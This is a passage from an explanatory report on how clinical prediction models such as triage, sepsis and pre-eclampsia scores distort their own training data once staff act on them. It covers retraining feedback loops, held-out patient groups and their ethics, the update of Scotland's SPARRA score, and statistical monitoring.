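Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models are close together when a model has little influence on the data. They are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the data. A triage model is supposed to have a large influence, so this guarantee is weakest where the model does the most good.

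Even with a limited budget, the scores that retraining settles on may not be best for patients. Liley and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of patient, whose untreated risks are 27% and 73%. Retraining settles on scores of 23% and 63%, and 42.8% of patients have the bad outcome. Giving scores of 0% and 100% instead costs the same and lowers the rate to 42.3%, because all the effort goes to the high-risk group. The gain is small, but the example shows that a hospital could improve patients' outcomes by using inaccurate scores.

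### When no single model is stable

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case with no stable model, in which an outcome always happens if the prediction is below ½ and never happens otherwise. A model that predicts 1 is wrong, so developers retrain it to predict 0. That is also wrong, so the predictions alternate forever as developers keep retraining.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that doctors create such a jump whenever they treat patients whose predicted probability is above a fixed threshold. A tiny change in the model moves some patients from no treatment to full treatment, so no finite ε describes the change in the data, and the 2020 theorem does not apply.

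No model is stable in the invented department, because each way of ranking patients produces records that contradict it. If the model puts patients with the sign first, the recorded rates are 5% for them and 6% for the others. If it puts them last, the rates are 36% and 4.7%. If it scores everyone equally and staff fill the places at random, the rates are about 30% and 5%.

Farina and Perdomo's solution is to draw a model at random from a set each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower error on the combined data. They prove that a nearly stable mixture always exists for convex losses, however strongly the models affect the data. In the invented department, such a mixture would put patients with the sign first on about 31 days in 32 and last on the rest. The combined records would show that about 6% of patients in each group deteriorated, so retraining would not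 favor either order. On average about 596 patients would deteriorate, 16 more than if the department had kept its first model. It would be hard to justify giving the sickest patients the lowest priority on some days for the sake of stability, and a nurse could not use a score of 6% for everybody to decide whom to see first.

The paper's main advance is that a developer has to try fewer models. With earlier methods, the number grew as a power of 1/ε, where ε now stands for the permitted error. The new method needs roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of settings in the model, and the researchers prove that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. For a model with 20 settings and a permitted error of 0.01, that comes to about 92 deployments, or 23 years at four a year. This is only a rough guide because the formula omits constant and smaller factors, but it suggests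 that the method suits websites better than hospitals.

If εβ/γ is 1 or less, a developer can get a single stable model by averaging the settings of the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture. This extends the older result to the case where εβ/γ is exactly 1.

### Recovering the untreated risk from successive scores

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, splits each outcome into a part that does not depend on the model and a part proportional to the model's own score. The score 0.5 − 0.4r has this form, with 0.5 as the "stable signal" and −0.4 as the strength of the feedback. Hardt shows that three successive scores are enough to recover both numbers. Suppose a hospital has lost its records from before the model and has only the scores 0.30, 0.38 and 0.348. Then

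feedback strength = (0.348 − 0.38) ÷ (0.38 − 0.30) = −0.4

stable signal = 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.50

The hospital has recovered the untreated risk of 50% from data that the model affected throughout. It can stop retraining and use that figure.

The calculation is fragile, however. If the last score were 0.368 because of chance, the estimated untreated risk would be 42.5%. The differences between scores shrink as retraining converges, so errors matter more the longer a hospital waits. Hardt also shows that, without further assumptions, the method fails if the signal or the feedback changes over time, as it would under drift. The method also requires a response proportional to the score. In the invented department, the successive scores for patients with the sign are 30%, 5% and 36%. From these, the formulas would estimate an untreated risk of 42%, which is higher than the true risk whether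 or not other people overtake these patients.

The paper's central result is that retraining can converge under strong feedback if developers penalize large scores. With a penalty of size δ, each retraining divides the new scores by 1 + δ, so retraining converges whenever the absolute value of the feedback strength is below 1 + δ. When the feedback is equally strong for everyone, the final scores are too small but keep the same order as the stable signal. The penalty would not stop the cycle in the invented department, because shrinking both groups' scores by the same factor leaves the same group in front.

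Feedback is unlikely to be equally strong for all patients, because some respond to treatment better than others. Hardt's formulas cover this case too. Suppose again that staff treat a share of each group equal to its score. Patients with a serious infection have a risk of 60% untreated and 10% treated, while patients with heart failure have a risk of 45% untreated and 40% treated. Without a penalty, retraining settles on scores of 0.60 ÷ 1.5 = 40% for infection and 0.45 ÷ 1.05 = 43% for heart failure. The patients with infections rank below those with heart failure, even though they have the higher untreated risk and ten times the benefit from treatment. Retraining can therefore converge smoothly and still give a lower rank to the patients whom treatment helps most.

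### Simulations on intensive care records

Before most of this theory existed, Adam, Chang and colleagues (*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, 2020) simulated repeated retraining on the records of 31,269 intensive care patients in Boston, about 10% of whom had died. As in the ECMO example, the error they studied was self-fulfilling, because doctors gave only comfort care to patients the model wrongly predicted would die.

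In the simulation, each false alarm that doctors believed became a recorded death. The initial models gave false alarms for 20% of patients who would have survived, and the researchers reset the alarm threshold after each update to try to keep that rate. When doctors always believed the model, the false alarm rate kept rising. With logistic regression, the AUC hardly changed because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, even though more of them crossed the threshold.

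Adam and colleagues also compared an updated model with one trained only once, on data labelled 1996 and 1997. The updated model did much better over the following two decades when there was no feedback, but the unchanged model did better when there was. Training only on the past year's data was among the worst ways to update, although earlier researchers had recommended it for dealing with drift. Training on all the data, including the original records, slowed the damage.

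The researchers rightly call this a worst-case analysis. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, false alarms for 20% of the 900 survivors would add 180 deaths in the first round, raising mortality from 10% to 28%, an increase any hospital would notice. The damage grew more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time. The simulation also treats low scores as harmless because a patient who will die regardless of treatment loses nothing by receiving it. That reasoning does not apply to a queue, where a low score can delay care that would have worked.

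One remedy was to discard the records of every new patient the model flagged and keep the original records. This worked almost as well as removing only the wrong labels, which no real hospital could identify. In the invented department, it would give rates of 30% with the sign and 5.5% without, so patients with the sign would still rank higher. But the department would learn nothing new about the sign after launch, and the 30% figure would slowly go out of date unless the department collected fresh outcomes from some held-out patients.

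Vaid and colleagues (2023) ran a larger simulation, using 130,000 critical care admissions to the Mount Sinai system in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. In their version, doctors act on correct predictions and prevent the outcome, as in the invented department. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes three scenarios, and I.M. Matters gives the losses:

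| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| A hospital uses a model for kidney injury, then builds a new one to predict death | 8% to 15% of specificity for the new model |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. According to HealthDay, the researchers measured the loss of specificity from retraining while requiring the model to flag 90% of the patients who had the outcome. The retrained model therefore caught as many true cases as before but raised more false alarms.

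The second scenario matters even for hospitals that have never retrained a model, because preventing kidney injury also changes which patients die, and this alters the records used to train a hospital's first model for predicting deaths. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected, and that developers simulate their updating plan at each site before using it. The wide ranges support simulating at each site, since a loss of 9% might be tolerable but one of 39% probably would not be.

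### A study in which retraining helped

A large study of emergency patients found clear benefits from retraining, although the simulations might suggest that hospitals should never do it. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used all 589,310 visits to the emergency department of one Western Australian hospital from 2016 to 2023. They trained a model on the first two years to predict at triage who would be admitted. They then tested it on each later quarter, alongside versions retrained every three or six months on all the data up to that point.

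| | Never retrained | Retrained every six months | Retrained every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average daily error in beds needed | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Retraining improved both the ranking and the forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need. The two retraining schedules did about equally well. Retraining did not entirely remove the effects of drift, since the error in the bed forecasts still grew over the six years for all three models. The worst quarter coincided with the state's first major wave of COVID-19.

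These results do not conflict with the simulations, because the model's predictions never affected patients' care. The researchers ran it "in silico", on records of past visits, so nurses never saw the predictions or used them to reorder the queue. The data changed only through drift, and updating also helped in the part of Adam and colleagues' simulation that had no feedback.

The study therefore supports retraining for forecasts that only help bed managers plan, the use Williams and colleagues intend. Liley and colleagues likewise accept naive updating when nobody uses the score to intervene. But even a bed forecast could affect its own labels. If managers opened more beds whenever the model predicted a busy day, doctors might admit some patients they would otherwise have sent home, and the next model would learn from those admissions.

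## Collecting outcomes the model has not influenced

It was safe to retrain the Western Australian model on new records because nurses never saw its predictions. A hospital that acts on its model's scores has to create records the model has not influenced or find them elsewhere. It can care for some patients without the score, set the priority of a few at random, use its records of who got which treatment, or use data from a hospital that has no model.

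### Held-out patients

Liley and colleagues suggested keeping a group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Staff give these held-out patients the care they would have given without the model, and developers fit the next model to this group alone.

Suppose the invented department holds out 1,000 patients, chosen at random, and gives them their own queue and staff. Staff see them in order of arrival, and 100 of them (10%) deteriorate. With the model, 58 would have deteriorated, so holding them out leads to 42 more deteriorations. Only the 200 patients with the warning sign are harmed. Their risk is 30% instead of 5%, so 50 more of them deteriorate. Among the other 800, 8 fewer deteriorate than with the model, because nobody is moved ahead of them.

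Few departments could run two separate queues. If the held-out patients wait in the ordinary queue, scored patients overtake them, 12% deteriorate instead of 10%, and the cost rises to 62.

The score does not directly influence held-out patients' records, but it can still influence them through the nurses. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), who develop the method in *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, note that staff may learn how a score behaves and apply this to patients without one. They do not think this is serious, because they regard a lasting change in staff behaviour as simply more drift. In triage it could be very serious. If nurses had learned from the model to rush every patient with the sign to a doctor, about 5% of the held-out patients with the sign would deteriorate, and the next model would treat the sign as harmless. The pneumonia records that made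 asthma look protective had the same fault. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving held-out patients separate staff, but this would help only if those staff had not already learned from the model.

### Random priority

A lottery overrides the nurses' habits by making some patients wait whom staff would normally rush through. In the lottery used earlier to score the model, 200 patients with the sign wait and 200 patients without it get their places. About 62 more patients deteriorate in the first group and about 10 fewer in the second, so about 52 more deteriorate overall.

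| Method | Extra deteriorations | Recorded risk for patients with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out 1,000 patients in their own queue | 42 | 30% |
| Hold out 1,000 patients in the shared queue | 62 | 36% |
| Make 200 patients with the sign wait by lot, and give their places to others by lot | 52 | 36% |

The second and third rows differ less than they appear to. Holding out 1,000 patients also makes 200 patients with the sign wait, and the figure of 62 is right only if nobody else benefits from the places they leave free. If the department gave those places to scored patients without the sign, the figure would again be about 52. The figure for the separate queue is lower, but that queue measures the risk with no model (30%) instead of the risk of waiting while the model runs (36%).

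With finer scores, a lottery could cause far less harm, because the hospital could swap only patients whose scores are nearly equal. Suppose one patient has a 12% risk of deteriorating if she waits and another has an 11% risk. The fast track divides both risks by six, so giving the place to the second patient instead of the first adds less than one percentage point to their combined risk. Two hundred such swaps would cause about two extra deteriorations. But the hospital would learn nothing from them about the patients at highest risk, whose outcomes the model masks most.

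Nurses should be free to overrule the lottery when a patient looks very ill. But each override removes a sick patient from the waiting group, so if analysts count only the patients who waited, they will underestimate the risk of waiting.

### Patients who had a score but no treatment

An apparent alternative to both methods is to train on patients whom the model scored but staff did not treat. No patient would have to give anything up, and treatment could not have masked these patients' outcomes.

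In the invented department this fails because every patient who was scored but not fast-tracked lacks the sign. If nurses let some patients with the sign wait, they would choose the ones who looked well. In the earlier example, 15% of such patients deteriorated, although the true risk of deteriorating while waiting was 36%.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a further reason in a supplement to their paper. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure that can endanger mother and baby. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. A held-out woman has no score, but her doctor may still prescribe aspirin on other grounds. The held-out group therefore shows the risk under ordinary care, which includes some treatment. Women who had a score and took no aspirin show the risk without treatment, but only for the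 kind of woman doctors chose not to treat.

### Adjusting for recorded treatments

A hospital that logs every treatment can try to calculate the risk under ordinary care instead of observing it. For triage patients with the same characteristics:

risk without the score = share who would wait without it × risk if they wait + share who would be fast-tracked without it × risk if fast-tracked

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that analysts could estimate the two shares by asking clinicians what they would do without a score. Boeken and colleagues similarly propose recording the priority a nurse intends to give. The two risks seem available from the records.

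As with weighting, the calculation fails if staff follow the score strictly, because then nobody with the sign waits. Randomness in treatment would solve this, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that a lot of it would be needed.

Unrecorded reasons for treatment also bias the result, and the bias changes once the model is in use. If nurses used to fast-track patients who looked grey but now follow the score, more of the patients who wait look grey, and the measured risk of waiting rises.

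Liley and colleagues also suggest measuring patients again after treatment. If a doctor lowers a patient's risk by stopping a dangerous drug, a second measurement shows that the patient no longer takes it, and developers can link the lower risk to that change. Measuring again would be less useful for a fast track, which gets a patient to a doctor sooner but does not remove the warning sign.

Liley and others had no held-out patients when they updated Scotland's score for emergency admissions. According to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, Liley's group gave each person the higher of the old score and a refitted one. In the invented department, this method would give patients with the sign a score of 30% and the rest 6%, so the ranking would not change. But a score could never fall below its old value, even if better ambulance care had made the sign harmless. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say the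 approach does not work in general.

### Hospitals without the model

Hospitals that never adopted the model and doctors who choose not to use it can supply outcomes without anyone having to withhold a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept such a natural held-out group only if its patients are typical of the population and its clinicians treat people as clinicians generally would without a score.

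The second condition is doubtful for individual doctors, since those who refuse a score may be unusually experienced or stubborn. Their patients may also share a queue with scored patients who overtake them. A separate hospital avoids the queueing problem, but waiting may be more or less dangerous there, and weighting cannot correct for that difference.

This source also shrinks as a model spreads. If NHS England gives its triage tool to every user of its app, as planned, few comparable patients will remain unaffected by the tool. A staggered launch provides unaffected outcomes for a while, from the sites that don't have the tool yet.

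### How many patients to hold out

A larger held-out group produces a better model, but more people go without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients and n is the number held out. The average cost is k₁ for a held-out patient and k₂(n) for a patient whose care the new model guides, where k₂(n) falls as n rises. The two groups come from different periods, because the hospital holds patients out towards the end of one model's use and the patients who benefit are treated under the next model.

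Harm here means the number of deteriorations. In the invented department, N is 10,000 and k₁ is 0.10, assuming that held-out patients have their own queue. Suppose k₂(n) = 0.058 + 5/n, where 0.058 is the rate with a perfectly trained model and 5/n is the increase from training on only n patients. With 100 training patients, the rate would be 0.108, which is worse than the 0.10 with no model. The break-even point is about 119 patients.

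| Held out | Deteriorations among held-out patients | Deteriorations among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 761 | 786 |
| 500 | 50 | 646 | 696 |
| 1,090 | 109 | 558 | 667 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 484 | 684 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 356 | 756 |

Multiplying out the formula leaves two terms that depend on n: 0.042n, the harm from withholding scores, and 5N/n, the harm from a poorly trained model. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best size is

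n = √(5N ÷ 0.042)

For 10,000 patients, this is a held-out group of about 1,090 (11%), and for 100,000 it is about 3,450 (3.5%). Ten times as many patients require a held-out group only about three times as large, so hospitals with similar patients could each hold out a smaller share of them by sharing one group.

Holding out too many patients does less harm than holding out too few. An excess of 545 patients would lead to about 8 extra deteriorations, while a shortfall of 545 would lead to about 23.

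The minimum of 667 deteriorations is 87 more than the 580 with the original model while that model remains accurate. If nothing has drifted, the department should therefore not update the model, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues agree. Holding patients out becomes worthwhile within a single period once drift has pushed the old model's total above 667. That minimum is also well below the average of 838 deteriorations a round under naive retraining.

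In practice, k₂(n) is the hardest part to estimate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest training models on samples of different sizes from earlier unaffected data, measuring how fast the prediction error falls, and converting error into harm, perhaps using expert opinion. A hospital could directly observe how error translates into harm by giving some patients scores from deliberately undertrained models, but the researchers call this ethically tenuous and expensive. They also assume that k₁ does not depend on n, but in a shared queue it does, because holding out more patients leaves fewer others to overtake them.

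### How the cost grows with the population

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove theorems about large populations. They measure excess harm, the number of bad outcomes beyond those that would occur if staff knew everyone's true risk.

| Strategy | Growth of excess harm with population size N |
|---|---|
| Never update | At least in proportion to N |
| Naive retraining | At least in proportion to N |
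| Held-out patients, fixed time between updates | In proportion to N, but close to the ideal |
| Held-out patients, more frequent updates in larger populations | In proportion to N^(2/3) |

The "ideal" in the third row is an imaginary developer who sees outcomes free of the model's influence without withholding a score from anyone. As the population grows, the ratio of the harm with held-out patients to the harm under this ideal approaches 1. Some harm still grows in proportion to N, because any model goes out of date between updates. If the hospital updates more often as N grows, a population eight times as large has only about four times the excess harm.

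The theorems assume that risks drift gradually, that patients arrive at a steady rate, that a model's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that excess harm is proportional to that error. The researchers show that weaker versions of the last assumption are enough, but the invented department doesn't satisfy even those. Its fast track depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that predicts 20% instead of 30% for patients with the sign does no harm. An old model with inaccurate probabilities but the right ranking could therefore outperform a held-out group indefinitely.

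The paper also argues that holding out patients often has no competitive alternative. It proves that any method whose predictions stay wrong, however much data it has, causes harm in proportion to N, as expected when every patient gets a wrong score. It makes the stronger claim that other methods can hardly avoid staying wrong, but the proof assumes that the developer has only scores and outcomes, with no record of treatments. Random priority with a complete log does record treatments, so the theorems don't show that it is worse than holding out patients.

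### The pre-eclampsia score

The paper's main application is ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score based on measurements from early pregnancy. The researchers first use deliberately exaggerated figures to show that naive retraining could raise some women's risk to 70%, compared with 60% if doctors had no score.

The number of women to hold out is then calculated for a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year. Developers refit the score every five years, so N, the number of pregnancies in that period, is 400,000. The calculation assumes that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk, and that aspirin reduces a woman's risk by 63%.

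The best holdout size is 12,684 women, or 3.2% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval of 10,811 to 14,556. About 2.35% of held-out women would develop pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.03% of women under the new score. Withholding the score would therefore cause about 41 extra cases over five years, or roughly one for every 310 women held out. The whole population would have 8,177 cases, compared with about 9,400 if nobody had a score.

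A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the model improves with more data, gives a best holdout size of 13,313 women, with a total of 8,164 cases. The total does not depend much on the exact size, and the researchers recommend holding out around 12,000 women late in the five-year period.

They did not have the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic records resembling it to estimate how the score improves with more training. Their estimate of the risk without a score comes from published studies and has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, which is half the gap between the two risks the calculation depends on. The right size for a real population could therefore lie well outside the stated interval.

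### The ethics of withholding a score

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine the moral case in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Two of them, Aslett and Liley, also helped to develop the method. They say a doctor who has an accurate score ought to consider it when treating a patient. But if every doctor always does so, developers can retrain only on outcomes the score has affected, and the score may get worse for everyone. A hospital must choose between leaving the model to go out of date, retraining it on affected outcomes and holding patients out. Each option harms somebody, so Chislett and colleagues argue that an option can't be ruled out just because it breaks an ethical principle.

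In the invented department, holding out 1,090 patients causes about 46 extra deteriorations among them. Naive retraining causes, on average, 258 more deteriorations per round than keeping the first model. The totals favour holding patients out, but they don't settle whether the department should pick a woman with the warning sign at random to face a 30% risk instead of 5%.

Researchers usually justify a randomised trial by equipoise, meaning that experts are unsure which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues say that this defence no longer applies once a score has been shown to help, because withholding it would harm patients, and a score that doesn't help shouldn't be used at all. Equipoise may exist when a hospital first launches a model. It could also return after years of drift, when staff no longer know whether the old score still helps. The hospital would then have a stronger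 case for withholding the score from some patients than it had soon after a successful trial.

A random held-out group can also help to resolve that doubt because it provides a comparison group. Ordinary monitoring of outcomes lacks one, as Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*. In a shared queue, however, the comparison overstates the model's benefit.

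#### Consent

Asking patients for permission respects their choices but biases the sample. In the hypothetical department, a well-informed patient with the sign would refuse and one without it might accept, so the volunteers would include few of the people whose outcomes the developers need. Chislett and colleagues also expect volunteers in real hospitals to be unrepresentative, and doubt that enough patients would volunteer.

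In Britain, a doctor doesn't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, and developers don't always need it to train one on health records. Chislett and colleagues think withholding a score is different, because it serves other people's interests. A patient who doesn't know she is in the held-out group would reasonably expect her doctor to use every available tool. They still think a hospital could sometimes justify random selection without consent, if the outcome poses no immediate serious danger and the patients are not especially vulnerable. They also warn that selecting patients this way could damage trust in the health service, and they want to know more about what patients think.

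Holding out whole hospitals, chosen at random, means that every patient in a hospital gets the same standard of care and no doctor has to ignore a score that colleagues are using. But people's care then depends on where they live. If the chosen hospitals serve mostly poor areas, those areas bear the burden, and the data may not represent everyone else.

#### Stopping rules

Chislett and colleagues want hospitals to minimise the risk to held-out patients, but they do not propose a rule for ending the holdout early. The usual rule in trials, to stop once one treatment is clearly better, would be little use because the hospital already believes that the score is better. The hospital could instead stop if harm to held-out patients exceeds what it expected by a set amount.

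For example, the invented department could review its separate queue after 500 held-out patients, when it expects 50 deteriorations, and end the arrangement if there have been 65 or more. If the true deterioration rate were 10%, this would happen by chance about 2% of the time. If the rate were 15%, it would happen about 90% of the time.

The department might also want to reveal a held-out patient's score whenever it is extremely high. This would protect the patients in most danger but remove them from the unaffected data, so the next model could not learn reliably about patients like them.

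#### Outcomes too grave for the method

Chislett and colleagues think a held-out group could be defensible for Scotland's score, which estimates a patient's risk of an emergency admission over the next year. A family doctor considers the score alongside much other information, so losing it is unlikely to do a patient immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, produces a new score every 15 minutes for patients who are already in hospital and may need treatment within minutes. Chislett and colleagues think holding out such patients, even with their consent, would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics".

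They acknowledge that an inaccurate sepsis score would also do more harm than an inaccurate admissions score. A more severe illness therefore raises the stakes on both sides, and severity alone doesn't settle the argument. They give extra weight to harm that a hospital knowingly imposes on a particular patient. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express a similar view mathematically. If it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, k₁ is infinite and the best held-out group is empty. They consider the method easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay or minor sexually transmitted infections.

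Emergency triage is much closer to sepsis than to tooth decay. A department that accepts this reasoning could still collect unaffected outcomes before launch by running the model without showing clinicians its output, as the nine hospitals did with the second Epic model. No patient there lost a score that staff had been relying on. After launch, the department could restrict its lottery to patients with nearly equal scores who are competing for the same place, since one of them has to wait anyway.

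## Releasing an updated model and monitoring it

Developers sometimes have to release an update when the old model has influenced all their outcome data. The team behind Scotland's emergency admission score, SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission), had to do this. Public Health Scotland recalculates the scores every month, and family doctors can look up those of their own patients.

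### Scotland's emergency admission score

Version 3 of SPARRA went into use in 2012/13, and its formula stayed fixed. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on the records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018. Family doctors could see version 3 scores throughout those years. If their follow-up had cut the risk of emergency admission for people with a certain lung disease from the 30% that version 3 predicted to 20%, version 4 would have learned to predict 20%. Doctors who saw only the new score might then have stopped the follow-up.

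Version 4 had an AUC of 0.799 on the recorded outcomes, compared with 0.781 for version 3. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, about 4,000 more were later admitted in version 4's group than in version 3's. Version 4 was also better calibrated for people whose two scores differed by more than ten percentage points. But all three comparisons are biased towards version 4 by an unknown amount, because doctors were acting on version 3's scores.

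#### Showing the higher score

Liley and colleagues would ideally have doctors act on the two scores in turn, but they consider this impractical and propose showing doctors only the higher score. People with the lung disease would keep their score of 30%.

They call the resulting loss of AUC and calibration mild, and show it in graphs without stating its size. They measured it on records that version 3 had influenced, so some of the apparent loss may come from correctly restoring risks that doctors had reduced.

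Some of the loss is real, because taking the higher of two uncertain estimates gives a figure that is too high on average. If a person's true risk is 20% and each score independently comes out at 15% or 25% with equal probability, the higher score is 25% three times in four. It averages 22.5%, although each score alone averages 20%. The versions also differ in that version 3 predicts emergency admission, while version 4 predicts admission or death. Deaths without an earlier admission made up about 5% of version 4's outcomes, so this difference probably matters little for most people.

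The rule protects people only if version 3 scored them correctly. If their risk has risen since 2012 and doctors' follow-up has hidden the rise, both scores may be too low. The agency would also have to keep calculating version 3 for as long as it used the rule, and a future version 5 would be trained on outcomes that the combined score had influenced. The rule would be harder to apply in an emergency department with a fixed number of fast-track places, because raising one patient's score can mean that another loses a place, whereas a family doctor can offer follow-up to one more patient.

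#### What happened at launch

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say the SPARRA team applied the higher-score rule, but the 2024 paper only proposes it. Some of the developers write on an undated web page, Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, that version 4 will soon replace version 3, but they do not mention the rule. It is therefore unclear whether family doctors have ever received the combined score. Neither account reports how admissions changed after a launch.

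The developers had built version 4 in a secure computing environment and could not take the trained model out, because it might have revealed information about patients. They had to train it again elsewhere before the launch. They reproduced the input data exactly but could not match the training, so they compared the new copy's AUC and calibration with the original's. A hospital in the same situation should log the copy it launches as a separate version.

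### Choosing how to release an update

| Choice | What favours it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | It still ranks patients well, or developers have no unaffected outcomes | Drift builds up |
| Replace it at once | Nobody uses the score to decide on care, or the old model is clearly doing harm | An error reaches every patient |
| Run the new model beside it, hidden from staff | The hospital needs to check software, inputs and disagreements | The old model still influences the outcomes used to compare them |
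| Launch in stages with a way back | Outcomes arrive quickly and sites can start at different times | Early sites bear the harm from any error |

A health service can keep the same model and still update people's scores. Liley and colleagues trained a model on data up to May 2014 and used it to score people at five later dates up to May 2017, with fresh information each time. Its AUC did not decline significantly. When they instead kept each person's first score, accuracy gradually fell because people's health had changed. Scotland could therefore update scores monthly for years without retraining. The test covers only three years in which version 3 was already in use, so it does not show how well a model would perform after a larger change in care.

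Running a new model in the background helps to find broken inputs and shows which patients' places would change, but it does not show which model is right about them. In the invented department, the naively retrained model would have a slightly better AUC than the old one. But the background run would also show that the new model would take all 2,000 patients with the warning sign off the fast track. A nurse or doctor who reviewed a few of those cases would probably stop the launch.

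If nobody did, a staged launch could still limit the harm. Suppose the department switches entirely to the new model and agrees to switch back if 26 or more of the first 300 patients deteriorate. Under the old model, the department would expect about 17 of them to deteriorate, and chance alone would trigger a switch back about 3% of the time. Under the new model, it would expect about 33, and the rule would trigger a switch back more than 90% of the time. About 16 extra patients would have deteriorated among those 300, compared with 517 over a full round of 10,000. Such a rule would be harder to apply to SPARRA, because its outcome takes up to a year to appear.

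The old model should also stay ready to run in case the update has to be withdrawn. Switching off every model would return the invented department to seeing patients in order of arrival and raise deteriorations from 580 to 1,000. A hospital that uses commercial software may not be able to go back to an old model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, point out that licences may forbid a hospital from recalibrating or retraining a product, and that drift has already forced hospitals to deactivate some. They found little guidance on when to pause a model or how to tell staff. After each update, one American surgical risk calculator displays a banner telling users that predictions may have changed and inviting them to report problems.

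Developers also have to decide when an update is worthwhile. Vallejos Group describes a method, AMUSE, that simulates possible drift and uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find a good updating strategy. For a triage model, the simulation would also need to include the model's effect on outcomes. Otherwise the resulting strategy could be to retrain often, which would start the model alternating between two rankings.

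### Alarms that mislead

Hospitals commonly monitor a model by comparing observed outcomes with predicted ones. Davis and colleagues did this for LACE+, a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no trend for two and a half years, but may have begun to fall in the last year. They note that a fall could mean better care or worse calibration. It could also mean that more patients were being readmitted to other hospitals, which the researchers did not count.

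Their second example was a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. They tracked how many patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The monthly figure was typically 19 in the first year and jumped to 136 in February 2021 because the medical center had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients. The model had not deteriorated, and the figure among the original group was still only 22.

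A successful triage model can cause a similar jump with no change in who is scored. In the invented department, the number of high scores for each deterioration rises from 3.3 before the launch to 20 afterwards. A manager who saw only this measure might conclude that the model now produces six times as many false alarms. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, warn that analysts may mistake a crisis that staff averted for a false alarm. They propose also storing the rule that turned each prediction into an action. For triage, this means adding the fast-track threshold and the number of free places to the deployment log. The paper sets out an agenda but does not test its proposals.

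An alarm can also fail to sound. If drift makes the warning sign more dangerous but the fast track still protects patients who have it, their recorded deterioration rate may barely change. The hospital would learn of the change in risk only when the fast track filled up and some of these patients had to wait.

### Statistical monitoring when the model affects outcomes

Statistical process control is a family of methods for detecting when a process has changed. An analyst calculates a running statistic and raises an alarm when it crosses a control limit, set to keep false alarms rare. One such statistic, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), adds up the differences between observed and expected outcomes. Suppose 6% of waiting patients are expected to deteriorate, but the rate has risen to 8%. After 1,000 patients, the sum will be about 20, whereas chance alone would typically move it by 7 or 8. A small,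 lasting change therefore becomes visible even if no single week looks unusual.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to models whose predictions prompt treatment. The simplest approach is to monitor only untreated patients, but tracking their AUC or error rate can cause false alarms, because the makeup of this group changes as clinicians' trust in the model changes. Weighting is unreliable because each patient's chance of treatment is hard to estimate while that trust is changing.

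Their solution is to monitor the outcome rate among untreated patients with the same score. If patients with a score of 30% become less likely to go untreated, fewer of them enter the calculation, but the expected rate among those who do stays the same. This works under either of two conditions:

- Exchangeability holds among patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics.
- Unrecorded reasons for treatment do bias the observed rate, but by a constant amount over time.

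The second condition is new and less demanding. In the earlier example, where nurses let well-looking patients with the sign wait, the observed rate of 15% was 21 points below the true risk of 36%. If the true risk rises to 46% and the gap stays the same, the observed rate rises to 25%, and the analyst correctly measures a ten-point increase without knowing the true risk.

The gap may not stay constant. If nurses come to trust the model more and let only the healthiest-looking patients wait, the observed rate falls even though the sign is as dangerous as before. Feng and colleagues describe one set of conditions under which the gap would stay constant, but these require staff to use what they notice only to add treatment, never to withhold it. Nurses would meet that requirement if they only moved patients up the queue, but not if they also let well-looking patients wait.

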